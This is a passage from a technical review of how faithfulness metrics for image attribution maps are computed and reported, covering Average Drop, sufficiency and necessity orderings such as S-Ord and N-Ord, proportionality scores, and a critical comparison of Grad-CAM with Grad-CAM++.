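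With either kind of rescaling, the test still depends on more than the ranking. Squaring the scores of the first map gives (1, 0.25), which keeps the order and the maximum but raises the drop from 7.5% to 14.2%. A similar effect can arise inside an attribution method. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) describe ScoreCAM++, a method that passes a network's activations through a function such as tanh to separate high values from low ones. It has a much lower Average Drop than its predecessor, Score-CAM, and they conclude that such choices can substantially affect faithfulness scores.

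Chattopadhyay and colleagues define Average Drop without mentioning rescaling. They introduce min-max rescaling later, as a "slight modification" for an experiment on locating objects. From that experiment, they infer that Grad-CAM's maps generally have lower intensity than those of Grad-CAM++. A soft mask with lower intensity produces a darker image, so some of the difference in Average Drop between the two methods could come from brightness.

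Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ set negative totals to zero, but many other methods keep negative scores, and multiplying a pixel by a negative score gives a brightness that no photograph contains. The tester can set negative scores to zero before multiplying. Min-max rescaling also removes negative values, but it sets only the lowest score to zero, so a pixel whose score was originally zero stays partly visible.

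The timing of the multiplication also matters, because most image classifiers expect pixel values with the dataset mean subtracted. A score of zero turns a pixel black if the tester multiplies before subtracting the mean, but gives it the mean colour if the tester multiplies afterwards.

### Hard masks and the share of pixels kept

A hard mask either keeps a pixel unchanged or removes it. In the two-pixel model, a hard mask that keeps the higher-scored pixel gives a confidence of 0.731 and a drop of 23.3% for all three maps, because the mask depends only on the order of the pixel scores. However, the tester has to choose a threshold, and a mask that keeps more of the image usually gives a lower drop.

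Chattopadhyay and colleagues used hard masks to check whether Grad-CAM++ did well only because its maps covered more of the image. For quantiles from 0 to 1, they blacked out every pixel below that quantile of the map and recorded the remaining confidence as a percentage of the original. The result is a LeRF curve with black as the replacement value and the starting confidence scaled to 100%. Average Drop with a hard mask measures the drop from 100% at one point on such a curve, except that it clips each image's drop before averaging.

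A quantile threshold keeps a fixed share of the pixels only if few of them have tied scores. Maps that set negative totals to zero can contain large areas of zeros. If 60% of the pixels score zero, the 50% quantile is also zero, and a rule that removes only the pixels below it removes nothing. Ranking the pixels and keeping a fixed number avoids this, provided the tester breaks ties at random.

Couairon and colleagues instead keep every pixel with a score above zero, so the share kept varies from map to map. They were testing upsamplers, programs that increase the resolution of a model's internal features, and used Grad-CAM as one of the tasks. The classifier was a vision transformer whose maps were enlarged from 14 × 14 cells to 224 × 224 pixels. The Average Drop ranged from 8.5% to 66.9% depending on the upsampler, with the same classifier, attribution method and evaluation images.

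Much of that range follows the size of the map. The upsampler with the lowest drop left 69.6% of pixels with a nonzero score, while the one with the highest drop left 9.4%. Couairon and colleagues also report that the latter failed to produce meaningful explanations for their classifier. Size doesn't explain the whole range, though. Bilinear interpolation had a drop of 19.0% with 59.9% of pixels nonzero, while their own upsampler had a slightly lower drop, 17.4%, with only 44.1%. Readers need the share of nonzero pixels next to each score to see that the second result is more impressive.

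### Predicted or true class, logit or probability

The choice between tracking the predicted class and the true class matters only when the model misclassifies an image, but then it can change the result a great deal. Suppose the model gives 0.70 to the wrong class and 0.02 to the true class. If the tester tracks the true class and its confidence falls to 0.01, the image counts as a 50% drop.

The 2017 definition uses the predicted class, which suits a test of why the model gave its answer. Couairon and colleagues avoid the question of which class to use by testing only on images that the model classified correctly. This makes the average less noisy, because correct predictions tend to be more confident, but the score then doesn't measure how well the maps explain the model's mistakes.

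The formula also needs probabilities, because a negative logit in the denominator gives a drop the wrong sign. If a logit falls from −2 to −3, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is −2, so a loss of evidence for the class enters the average as −50% and improves the score. Papers on the metric often use phrases such as "output score" and "classification score", which could refer to either logits or probabilities.

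### How later papers run the test

*Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping* (Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for attribution formulas that score well on a chosen metric. For one experiment, the researchers chose Average Drop and repeated a setting from the 2017 paper, with the VGG-16 network and 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007. They use a soft mask and print the formula without the division by the number of images. Their score for Grad-CAM++ is 0.2049, which must be an average expressed as a fraction, because the printed formula would give more than 50,000.

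Their scores for both Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are within two percentage points of the originals, even though they used a different copy of the network. This is some evidence that the soft-mask version of the test is reproducible, at least when the architecture and the images stay the same.

*Towards interpretable AI with quantum annealing feature selection* (Venturelli, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes Average Drop differently, with the tester blacking out all pixels that the explanation map excludes. This sounds like a hard mask, but the definition gives no threshold for excluding a pixel. It does include the division by the number of images.

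They also report a score for each of the ten classes in their dataset, STL-10, and these scores differ widely from the average. For a network with 16 feature maps (the grids of activations that Grad-CAM combines), Grad-CAM's average drop was 9.25%, but the drop was 47.7% for dogs and 0.08% for trucks. Dogs alone account for just over half of the average.

Venturelli and colleagues explain a prediction with a selected subset of the network's feature maps. In a network with 512 feature maps, changing one setting to keep more of them lowered the average drop from 18.4% to 6.28%, close to Grad-CAM's 5.27%. They recommend adjusting this setting until the drop approaches that of established methods, so the close match is weak evidence that the selected features are equally good. They also warn that the metric is sensitive to the number of feature maps selected and that a lower drop does not necessarily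 mean a more faithful explanation.

| Source | Mask | Model and images | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | Soft | VGG-16, AlexNet and ResNet-50 on ImageNet and PASCAL VOC 2007 | Percentage |
| Luque-Cerpa and colleagues | Soft | VGG-16 on 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007 | Fraction |
| Couairon and colleagues | Hard, keeping scores above zero | ViT-B/16 on 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet images | Percentage |
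| Venturelli and colleagues | Excluded pixels set to black | ResNet-18 on STL-10 | Percentage per class, and the mean over classes |

The name "Average Drop" can also refer to a test of whether the highlighted features are necessary, rather than sufficient. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *G-CAME*, use it this way for object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. They fade the pixels with the top 20% of scores in the map towards the image's mean colour and leave the rest visible. They then multiply the detector's new confidence by the overlap between the new box and the original one, so the score also falls if the box moves.

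Removing the highlighted part makes this a test of necessity, so a larger drop is better. The formula for the drop is otherwise the same. Nguyen and colleagues report 42.3% for a rival method, D-RISE, and 36.8% for their own, so D-RISE did better. A reader who assumed that a smaller drop is better, as in the usual test, would conclude the opposite.

Eshghi and colleagues reviewed 57 papers on Grad-CAM and related methods. They found that evaluation protocols remain fragmented, and they compare figures only where the methods share a protocol. Copying an Average Drop score from one paper into another paper's table is safe only if both used the same protocol.

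### What to report

For others to reproduce an Average Drop, a report has to state:

- the model, its weights and its preprocessing, including whether the multiplication by the mask comes before or after subtraction of the dataset mean;
- the dataset, the number of images, and whether they include images that the model misclassifies;
- whether the class is the predicted one or the true one, and whether the score is a softmax probability;
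- the upsampling method;
- the treatment of negative scores and the exact rescaling formula;
- whether the mask is soft or hard and, if hard, the threshold, the rule for ties and the average share of pixels kept;
- the replacement value for removed pixels;
- whether the drop is clipped at zero for each image, and whether the average runs over images or over classes;
- the unit (fraction or percentage) and which direction is better;
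- for Win %, the rival method and the rule for ties.

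## Scoring the sufficiency order

Wang and colleagues group Least Relevant First with Average Drop because both test whether the features with positive scores can support the prediction on their own. Their other group contains MoRF and the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the area between a MoRF curve and a horizontal line at the intact image's class score. MoRF and AOPC carry the same information, since a lower curve leaves more area above it. A map does well on both when its top features are necessary for the prediction.

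Wang and colleagues argue that existing attribution methods were mostly designed to capture necessity and that sufficiency should have its own score. They build one by loosening definitions from logic to fit a network.

### Orderings in logic

Suppose a statement depends on several conditions, and someone has listed the conditions from most to least important. Wang and colleagues judge the list by its prefixes, meaning its first entry, its first two entries, and so on. One list has a better necessity order than another if removing a shorter prefix breaks the statement. It has a better sufficiency order if a shorter prefix establishes the statement. For a list a₁, …, a_n and a statement P, the quantities to compare are

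necessity: the smallest i for which {a_i, …, a_n} ⊭ P

sufficiency: the smallest i for which {a₁, …, a_i} ⊨ P,

where ⊨ means "establishes" and ⊭ means "does not establish". Smaller is better in both cases.

The two orders can favour different lists. Take the statement "(A and B) or (C and D)".

| List | Shortest prefix that establishes the statement | Shortest prefix whose removal breaks it |
|---|---|---|
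| A, B, C, D | 2 entries | 3 entries |
| A, C, B, D | 3 entries | 2 entries |

Putting A next to B completes one pair quickly, which is good for sufficiency, but removing A and B leaves C and D intact, so the statement still holds. Putting A next to C damages both pairs at once but completes neither.

Removing a condition in logic differs slightly from removing a pixel. In the statement "A and not B", condition A alone isn't sufficient, because B might be true. But a tester who removes B by setting it to zero makes B false, so the statement is true whenever A is. The definitions therefore match removal tests only for statements without negation. In a network, features that count against the class act like negated conditions.

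### From a statement to a class score

Because a network's class score can fall gradually, Wang and colleagues average it over the whole run. Their necessity score, N-Ord, takes four steps.

1. Rank the pixels from the highest score to the lowest, and discard every pixel with a score of zero or less. Call the number of remaining pixels M.
2. Remove these pixels from the intact image one at a time, highest first. Record the class score R_m after m removals, from m = 0 to m = M.
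3. Subtract y_b, the class score of an empty image in which every pixel has the replacement value, and set any negative result to zero.
4. Average the M + 1 results.

As a formula,

N-Ord = 1/(M+1) · Σ_{m=0}^{M} max(R_m − y_b, 0).

Lower is better, because the class score should fall early.

To compute S-Ord, the sufficiency score, the tester starts from the empty image, adds the same M pixels in order from highest to lowest attribution, and records the class score R′_m at each step. A higher S-Ord is better, because the class score should recover early. If the run covered every pixel and had no clipping, it would produce the LeRF curve in reverse.

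*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) also states this identity, but its labels are easy to misread. Its "LeRF" version of insertion adds the least relevant pixels first. This gives the same area as removing the most relevant pixels first, so it tests necessity despite the name.

### The clipping in S-Ord

The formula for S-Ord in the paper conflicts with the sentence that explains it. With y₀ for the intact image's class score, the formula averages

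min(R′_m, R′_M) − y₀.

This caps each score at R′_M, the class score with all M positive pixels in place, and then subtracts the intact score. But according to the sentence below the formula, the minimum clips scores above the original output, which would be min(R′_m, y₀). Wang and colleagues' preprint and published workshop paper both contain this conflict.

The values Wang and colleagues report can't come from subtracting y₀, since that would make almost every S-Ord value negative. Their first preprint gives values from 0.14 to 0.44 for a photograph of a duck that the model classified with a confidence of 0.99. Subtracting y_b, as in N-Ord, gives positive values. Choosing y₀ or y_b doesn't affect which map scores best on a given image, because both are the same for every map.

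The cap can affect the winner, because R′_M differs between maps. The calculations below follow the explanatory sentence and cap at the intact score:

S-Ord = 1/(M+1) · Σ_{m=0}^{M} [min(R′_m, y₀) − y_b].

The readings give different scores for the four-input model from the LeRF test, whose class score was 0.9 for the intact input and 0.1 for the empty one. If a map gives positive scores only to x₁ and x₃, in that order, the insertion curve is 0.1, 0.7, 1.0, and S-Ord is the mean of 0, 0.6 and 0.8, or 0.47. Capping at R′_M instead gives 0.50, because it includes the rise above the intact score. The formula as printed gives −0.30, even though the map ranks these inputs as well as possible.

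### Three maps for one model

Wang and colleagues use the model max(x₁, x₂) to argue for a separate sufficiency score. All three inputs equal 1, and x₃ has no effect on the output. Their three maps, written as scores for x₁, x₂ and x₃, are A₁ = (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), A₂ = (2/3, 0, 1/3) and A₃ = (2/3, 1/3, 0). Following each ranking through all three features gives these curves.

| Map | Ranking | Removing the highest first | Mean | Adding the highest first | Mean |
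|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | x₃, x₂, x₁ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |
| A₂ | x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| A₃ | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |

A₁ and A₂ have the same rankings as the bad and better maps compared earlier, which tie under MoRF but not under LeRF or insertion. A₂ and A₃ tie under insertion, and only MoRF separates them.

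The paper contains some labeling errors in this example. The caption for the plot of the removal curves says that A₂ and A₃ overlap, but the overlapping curves are those of A₁ and A₂. The text says that A₂ places x₁ ahead of x₃ and then that A₂ fails to do so, but the second mention must refer to A₁. A version of the preprint also calls the features a, b and c in one sentence and x₁, x₂ and x₃ elsewhere.

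N-Ord and S-Ord both discard features with a score of zero, so they do not average these full curves. Discarding them removes x₂ from A₂ and x₃ from A₃, which makes their runs one step shorter.

| Map | Positive features | N-Ord (lower is better) | S-Ord (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| A₂ | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| A₃ | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The S-Ord comparison still holds, but N-Ord now ranks A₂ below A₁. A₂ gives x₂ a score of zero, so the tester stops before removing it and never observes the drop in output. The example should show the reverse, because A₂ is the better map.

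Discarding features can also distort S-Ord. The map (1, 0, 0) has one positive feature, x₁, and that feature is sufficient. Its curve is 0, 1, so its S-Ord is 0.50, the same as for A₁. The empty image always contributes a zero to the average, and here that zero is one of only two points.

A photograph has too many pixels for that one zero to matter, but having more positive pixels still raises a map's S-Ord. Suppose two maps agree on the top 1,000 pixels, and the class score jumps from zero to its intact value of 1 when the tester adds the last of them. If the first map has 2,000 positive pixels, its S-Ord is about 0.50. If the second has 40,000, its S-Ord is about 0.97. The extra 38,000 pixels don't change the class score, but they almost double the S-Ord. Scoring every map over the same number of pixels avoids this.

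The duck photograph seems to show the same effect. In the preprint, a random map has an N-Ord of 0.68 and an S-Ord of 0.22. On a full run the two should nearly agree, as LeRF and MoRF do for random rankings. The gap probably arises because the random map had positive scores on only some of the pixels. N-Ord would then start with the whole image and stop with part of it left, while S-Ord would start with nothing and stop with part of the image restored.

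### What each test depends on

LeRF depends on the ranking of all the features, while S-Ord depends on which features have positive scores and how those features are ranked. Adding 0.1 to every score in A₂ makes all three scores positive and raises its S-Ord from 0.67 to 0.75, but its LeRF curve stays the same.

In their preprint, Wang and colleagues describe S-Ord as inspired by Average Drop, which measures only the final score. That description of Average Drop is exact for a hard mask that keeps every pixel with an attribution above zero, because the masked image is then the last one in the S-Ord run and the drop is max(0, y₀ − R′_M)/y₀. With a soft mask, the drop also depends on the size of the attributions, but it is still a single point, not a curve.

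The three maps for max(x₁, x₂) get different results on these tests. The soft mask in this table divides each map by its highest score before multiplying.

| Map | Full LeRF mean | S-Ord | Average Drop, hard mask | Average Drop, soft mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% | 33% |
| A₂ | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0% | 0% |
| A₃ | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0% | 0% |

The hard mask does not reveal A₁'s mistake, because A₁ gives all three inputs positive scores, so the mask keeps the whole input. The soft mask reveals it by dimming x₂ to 2/3, but only because of the size of the scores. If the scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 1, the drop would be only 1%, even though x₃ would still rank first.

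A low Average Drop doesn't show how early the class score recovers. We also can't tell from a good S-Ord how far the score recovers by the end. Wang and colleagues found images on which the score stayed very low even after every positive pixel was added. Reporting R′_M/y₀ next to S-Ord reveals such cases.

Every test that follows a ranking also assumes that the same ranking works for any number of features. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* calls this assumption monotonicity and considers it arguably unrealistic for many models. Without it, a researcher would need a separate map for each number of features kept. For example, in the model max(0.5·x₃, x₁·x₂) with all inputs equal to 1, the best single feature is x₃, which gives 0.5, but the best pair is x₁ and x₂, which gives 1. A ranking that starts with x₃ has the insertion curve 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, and one that starts with x₁ and x₂ has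 0, 0, 1, 1. Both average 0.5, though the first is better for choosing one feature and the second for choosing two.

### Proportionality

A ranking can show that one feature matters more than another, but not how much more. Wang and colleagues use the model 2x₁ + x₂ with both inputs equal to 1, so x₁ contributes twice as much as x₂. Any map that scores x₁ above x₂ gets the same S-Ord, even if it gives x₁ nine times the score of x₂, which would lead a reader to overestimate x₁.

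Their remedy is a requirement that equal shares of attribution should produce equal changes in the output. To test this for sufficiency, the tester picks a share k of the total positive attribution. Starting from the empty image, the tester adds the highest-scored pixels until their scores sum to that share, and records the class score. The tester then starts again and adds the lowest-scored positive pixels until they reach the same share. If the scores are proportional, the two recordings should agree. Total Proportionality for Sufficiency (TPS) adds up the disagreement over all shares:

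TPS = 1/(r′·y₀) · ∫₀¹ |R′_high(k) − R′_low(k)| dk, with r′ = min(R′_M/y₀, 1).

A lower TPS is better. If all the positive pixels together don't restore the intact image's score, the factor r′ falls below 1, which makes TPS worse. Total Proportionality for Necessity (TPN) is the corresponding measure for removing pixels from the intact image.

The following results are for the model 2x₁ + x₂, with the points on each curve joined by straight lines. S-Ord is given as a fraction of the intact output, which is 3.

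| Scores for x₁ and x₂ | S-Ord | TPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 on average over the tie | 0.17 |

The map with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 exaggerates x₁, and TPS detects this but S-Ord can't. However, TPS rates the map with equal scores as better, even though that map doesn't rank x₁ above x₂. So TPS can't replace S-Ord, and a map with a good TPS may still be useless for choosing which features to keep.

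Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), a later metric, combines order and size in one number. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes how MAS compares the share of the total attribution added so far with the model's response at each step of an insertion run. MAS then adjusts the insertion curve for the mismatch. In the model 2x₁ + x₂, adding x₁ restores two thirds of the output. In the map with scores of 2/3 and 1/3, x₁ also has two thirds of the attribution, so there is no mismatch. In the map with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, x₁ has 90% of the attribution, so the mismatch is 0.23.

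Like Average Drop scores, MAS scores depend on how the test is run. *FRInGe* (2026) starts insertion from a copy of the image blurred with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. It replaces each insertion curve with its running maximum, which hides any drop in the class score when a feature is added. It also excludes some images from the MAS average, based on the model, the image and the blurred copy but not the attribution method. *Tracing the Evidence* instead clips its curves to the range from 0 to 1.

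### Which methods did well

Wang and colleagues computed all four scores for seven attribution methods on 9,600 ImageNet photographs, using the VGG-16 network. The seven include SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Guided Backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients back through the network.

| Score | Methods with relatively good results |
|---|---|
| N-Ord | DeepLIFT |
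| S-Ord | Grad-CAM |
| TPN | Saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, by a small margin |
| TPS | LRP and Guided Backpropagation, by a small margin |

No method did best on all four. The results appear only as box plots, so the size of Grad-CAM's lead on S-Ord is hard to state precisely.

Grad-CAM did poorly on TPS despite its good S-Ord. Wang and colleagues don't find this surprising, since nothing in Grad-CAM's upsampling makes a pixel's score proportional to its effect. In a conference talk, they applied this reasoning to a photograph of a woman with a dog. They read the area Grad-CAM highlighted as sufficient for the class "dog" without the woman, but warned against treating its brighter parts as much more sufficient than its dimmer ones.

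Grad-CAM had similar results in an earlier experiment. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues ranked eight methods image by image on Caltech-256, another set of object photographs, using a VGG-16 network that was 64.7% accurate. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation most often came first on S-Ord, but Grad-CAM's most common rank on TPS was sixth. The necessity results differed more between datasets. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad most often came first on N-Ord with Caltech-256, whereas DeepLIFT did best with ImageNet. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues also advised against using saliency maps to find necessary features, yet these maps were among the better methods on TPN in the published paper. They changed both the dataset and the TPN penalty between the two versions, so it isn't clear which change was responsible.

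Grad-CAM may lead on S-Ord partly because of the shape of its maps. Its top pixels form connected patches, while those in gradient maps tend to be scattered, and a network may recognise a patch of fur more easily than the same number of isolated pixels. The number of positive pixels could also matter, as in the example with 2,000 and 40,000, but the paper doesn't report that number for each method.

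Guided Backpropagation's results are a reason not to trust either sufficiency score alone. The method did well on both S-Ord and TPS, but Wang and colleagues drew no conclusions from this because it had done badly on an earlier sanity check of whether its maps reflect the model.

### Whether necessity and sufficiency exclude each other

If a model returns x₁ and ignores every other input, x₁ is both necessary and sufficient, and any map that ranks it first has the best possible order by both criteria. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that necessity and sufficiency are "generally mutually exclusive" in logic and that their experiment shows the same pattern.

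A feature can't be necessary if a different feature is sufficient by itself. For a photograph of an English springer, Wang and colleagues use the DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM maps to conclude that the dog's body is necessary and its head sufficient. Taken strictly, these can't both be true, because a model that recognises the breed from the head alone doesn't need the body. The interpretation can hold only as a matter of degree, if the body adds a good deal of confidence and the head can supply part of it. Showing the model the head alone, and then the photograph without the body, would test this.

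A sufficient set of features must contain every necessary feature, since otherwise the prediction would hold without one of them. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* gives a model that returns 1 if 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. When all inputs equal 1, x₁ is necessary but no single feature is sufficient, and x₁ with either of the others makes a sufficient pair. Removing features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ changes the prediction after one removal, and adding them in that order restores it after two additions. No other order does either in fewer steps.

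The sufficiency and necessity orders conflict when the model has alternative routes to its prediction and each route needs several features. In "(A and B) or (C and D)", the best lists for sufficiency start with a complete pair, while the best lists for necessity start with one feature from each pair, so no list can be best for both. Photographs probably contain many such alternatives, because a model might recognise a dog from its eyes and nose together or from its legs and tail together. A trade-off between the two orders is therefore plausible for some models and images.

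The experiments don't establish a general trade-off either. None of the seven methods won overall, but that could be because none of them is very good. On the duck photograph in the preprint, Grad-CAM had the best S-Ord and the second-best N-Ord, 0.13 against DeepLIFT's 0.10. Across the eight attribution methods, the two rankings have a weak positive correlation of about 0.25. If the two were mutually exclusive, the correlation should be negative. One photograph isn't enough to settle the question, but these results don't support the claim. Similarly, in the max(x₁, x₂) example, A₃ has the best N-Ord and ties for the best S-Ord.

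### Other formal accounts

Watson and colleagues compare their probability of sufficiency to the precision of a classifier that predicts the outcome whenever a given factor is present. They pair it with a probability of necessity, which corresponds to the classifier's recall, or how often the factor is present when the outcome occurs. Both can equal 1, but they trade off when an analyst collects all the minimal factors whose probability of sufficiency exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold leaves fewer factors, which together account for fewer of the cases with that outcome.

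Watson and colleagues also connect sufficiency to Shapley values, which are widely used for attribution. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the expected output when it joins a subset of the other features, taken over all such subsets. The expected output with a subset held fixed measures that subset's sufficiency, so a Shapley value is a feature's average contribution to sufficiency. S-Ord uses only the subsets that occur along one ranking.

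*Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) uses a single probability that a set of features is both necessary and sufficient. Its method, FANS, runs a perturbation test for each property. Each test has a factual stage, which uses observed samples to approximate the relevant conditional distribution, and an interventional stage. FANS then searches for the set of features with the highest probability of being both, which would make little sense if the two properties excluded each other.

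*A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) criticises existing faithfulness tests for using only the ranking of the attribution values and ignoring the values themselves. It proposes measuring soundness, which is how far the highlighted features are predictive, and completeness, which is how well the map reveals all the predictive features. In the max(x₁, x₂) model, a map that highlights only x₁ is sound because x₁ is predictive, but incomplete because x₂ is predictive too. LeRF still gives this map the best possible score, so what DFKI calls "completeness" when describing LeRF doesn't fit this definition. For methods such as Integrated Gradients, "completeness" has a third meaning, which is that the scores sum to the change in output between the empty and intact inputs.

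*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) associates sufficiency with having no false negatives, meaning that the map leaves out nothing important. But in the same model, A₂ leaves out x₂, which is as important as x₁, and still gets the highest S-Ord of the three maps. A sufficiency test detects a missing feature only if the highlighted features can't make up for it.

Papers differ on whether a higher or lower "sufficiency" score is better. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a lower sufficiency score means a more faithful explanation, whereas a higher S-Ord is better. The paper also reports that established faithfulness criteria can rank the same two explanations differently.

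## What the tests show about Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM++ had a lower Average Drop than Grad-CAM in every comparison in the 2017 paper by Chattopadhyay and colleagues. Most later papers also report a lower drop for Grad-CAM++, but the size of the difference varies widely. Tests that use only the ranking of the pixels give mixed results.

### How the two methods weight feature maps

A network's last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Let A^k_ij be the value of feature map k in cell (i, j), and Y^c the score for class c. Both methods give each feature map a weight w_k, add up the weighted maps and set negative totals to zero:

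L^c_ij = max(0, Σ_k w_k · A^k_ij).

They differ only in the weights. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all Z cells of the feature map:

w_k = (1/Z) · Σ_{i,j} ∂Y^c/∂A^k_ij.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that this average favours patterns that cover a large area. In their example, three feature maps of 80 cells have 15, 4 and 2 active cells. Active cells have a value and a gradient of 1, and in all other cells both are 0. Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the part of the object that activates the first map appears 7.5 times as bright as the part that activates the third. To make all three parts equally bright, Chattopadhyay and colleagues divide each gradient by the total gradient of its feature map, which gives every map a weight of 1.

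The general formula for Grad-CAM++ is

w_k = Σ_{i,j} α^k_ij · max(0, ∂Y^c/∂A^k_ij).

This changes Grad-CAM in two ways. It discards negative gradients, and it gives each cell its own coefficient α. Chattopadhyay and colleagues derive α from the second and third derivatives of the class score. They take Y^c to be exp(S^c), where S^c is the logit, and assume that the remaining layers are linear or use ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero. The coefficient then simplifies to

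α^k_ij = 1 / (2 + g · Σ_{a,b} A^k_ab), with g = ∂S^c/∂A^k_ij.

This formula doesn't reproduce the equal weights in the example. If g is 1 in every active cell, α is 1/17, 1/6 and 1/4 for the three maps, and the weights are proportional to 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, which is much more even than Grad-CAM's 7.5 : 2 : 1. If g is 0.01, α is close to 1/2 for all three maps and the weights have a ratio of about 7.0 : 2.0 : 1, almost the same as Grad-CAM's. The coefficients even out the weights only when the gradients are large enough, relative to the activations, for the second term in the denominator to matter.

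### Why a broader map loses less confidence

If the three patterns in the example lie in different parts of the image, and the tester divides each attribution map by its highest score, Grad-CAM leaves 15 cells at full brightness and dims four cells to 27% brightness and two to 13%. With equal weights, all 21 cells stay at full brightness. The mask's average value is 0.20 with Grad-CAM and 0.26 with equal weights.

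Both maps highlight the same 21 cells, so a hard mask that keeps every cell that scores above zero would produce the same image and the same drop for both. A soft mask made from the second map leaves every part of the object at least as bright as one made from the first, so the model usually keeps more of its confidence. In the extreme case, a map that scores every pixel 1 has a drop of zero, although it explains nothing.

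Discarding negative gradients also tends to broaden the map. In Grad-CAM, a feature map whose gradients average below zero gets a negative weight, so it subtracts from the total and can push cells to zero. If the feature maps come out of a ReLU, no weight in Grad-CAM++ is negative, so nothing is subtracted and a cell scores zero only if every feature map with a positive weight is zero there.

In the 2017 experiment on locating objects, Chattopadhyay and colleagues quantified the lower intensity of Grad-CAM's maps. Using images from PASCAL VOC 2012, they kept the pixels in each rescaled map whose values exceeded a threshold and measured their overlap with the box annotators had drawn around the object.

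| Threshold | Overlap, Grad-CAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ perform almost equally well when every pixel with a nonzero score is counted. As the minimum score for counting a pixel rises, Grad-CAM does worse than Grad-CAM++ because more of the region it highlights has low scores.

### The 2017 results

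Before Average Drop existed, *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) compared its maps with occlusion maps, which record how the class score changes when a patch of the image is covered. Over 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, the rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, the method it generalises. Because this test compares ranks, a brighter map has no advantage.

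Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ by running Average Drop on three image classifiers and on C3D, a network that recognises sports in video.

| Network and data | Average Drop, Grad-CAM | Average Drop, Grad-CAM++ | Increase, Grad-CAM | Increase, Grad-CAM++ | Win %, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 46.56 | 36.84 | 13.42 | 17.05 | 70.72 |
| VGG-16, VOC 2007 | 28.54 | 19.53 | 21.43 | 18.96 | 61.47 |
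| AlexNet, ImageNet | 82.86 | 62.75 | 3.16 | 8.24 | 86.56 |
| AlexNet, VOC 2007 | 45.82 | 29.16 | 14.38 | 19.76 | 72.79 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 30.36 | 28.90 | 22.11 | 22.16 | 60.51 |
| ResNet-50, VOC 2007 | 20.86 | 16.19 | 21.99 | 19.52 | 58.61 |
| C3D, Sports-1M | 95.26 | 59.79 | 0.84 | 6.68 | 94.09 |

Grad-CAM++ has the lower Average Drop in all seven rows, but Grad-CAM has the higher Increase in Confidence on VOC 2007 with both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The paper still presents the VGG-16 results on VOC 2007 as further evidence that Grad-CAM++ is superior. The two measures are compatible, because a method can lose less confidence when confidence falls and still raise it less often, but together they show that the claim of general superiority is too strong.

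The lead is also much smaller on the most accurate of the three image classifiers. On ImageNet, it shrinks from 20 percentage points with AlexNet to less than 1.5 with ResNet-50, where the scores for Increase in Confidence are also nearly equal.

The largest gap between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ is on 3,000 video clips from Sports-1M, where each explanation map is a masked clip of 16 frames. With Grad-CAM's masks, the model lost 95% of its confidence on average, so the masks left almost nothing it could use. In a clip of indoor soccer, Grad-CAM highlighted only parts of a player's body, while Grad-CAM++ highlighted the whole pitch and emphasised two players. The model may have needed the pitch to recognise the sport, or it may have done better with Grad-CAM++ simply because more of the clip was visible. Average Drop can't distinguish between these explanations.

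Chattopadhyay and colleagues also ran a hard-mask check, which removes the same share of the image's pixels under each map. The model kept at least as much confidence with Grad-CAM++ as with Grad-CAM at every quantile. This is better evidence for Grad-CAM++'s ranking of pixels than the Average Drop scores, because a brighter map or a larger highlighted area gives it no advantage here. Large areas of zeros could make the shares unequal, but that would help the map with more zeros, which is probably Grad-CAM's. The paper shows the result only as a plot, without the area under the curve or a measure of uncertainty, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

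The Grad-CAM++ paper also reports a study in which 13 people with no background in the field chose which map best described the object in each of 250 images. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM received 56.08, and the answer "same" received 84.23. The paper treats this as evidence of trust in the model. But the study measures how plausible the maps look to people, who may well prefer a map that covers the whole object even if the model relies on only part of it.

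### How much positive gradients explain

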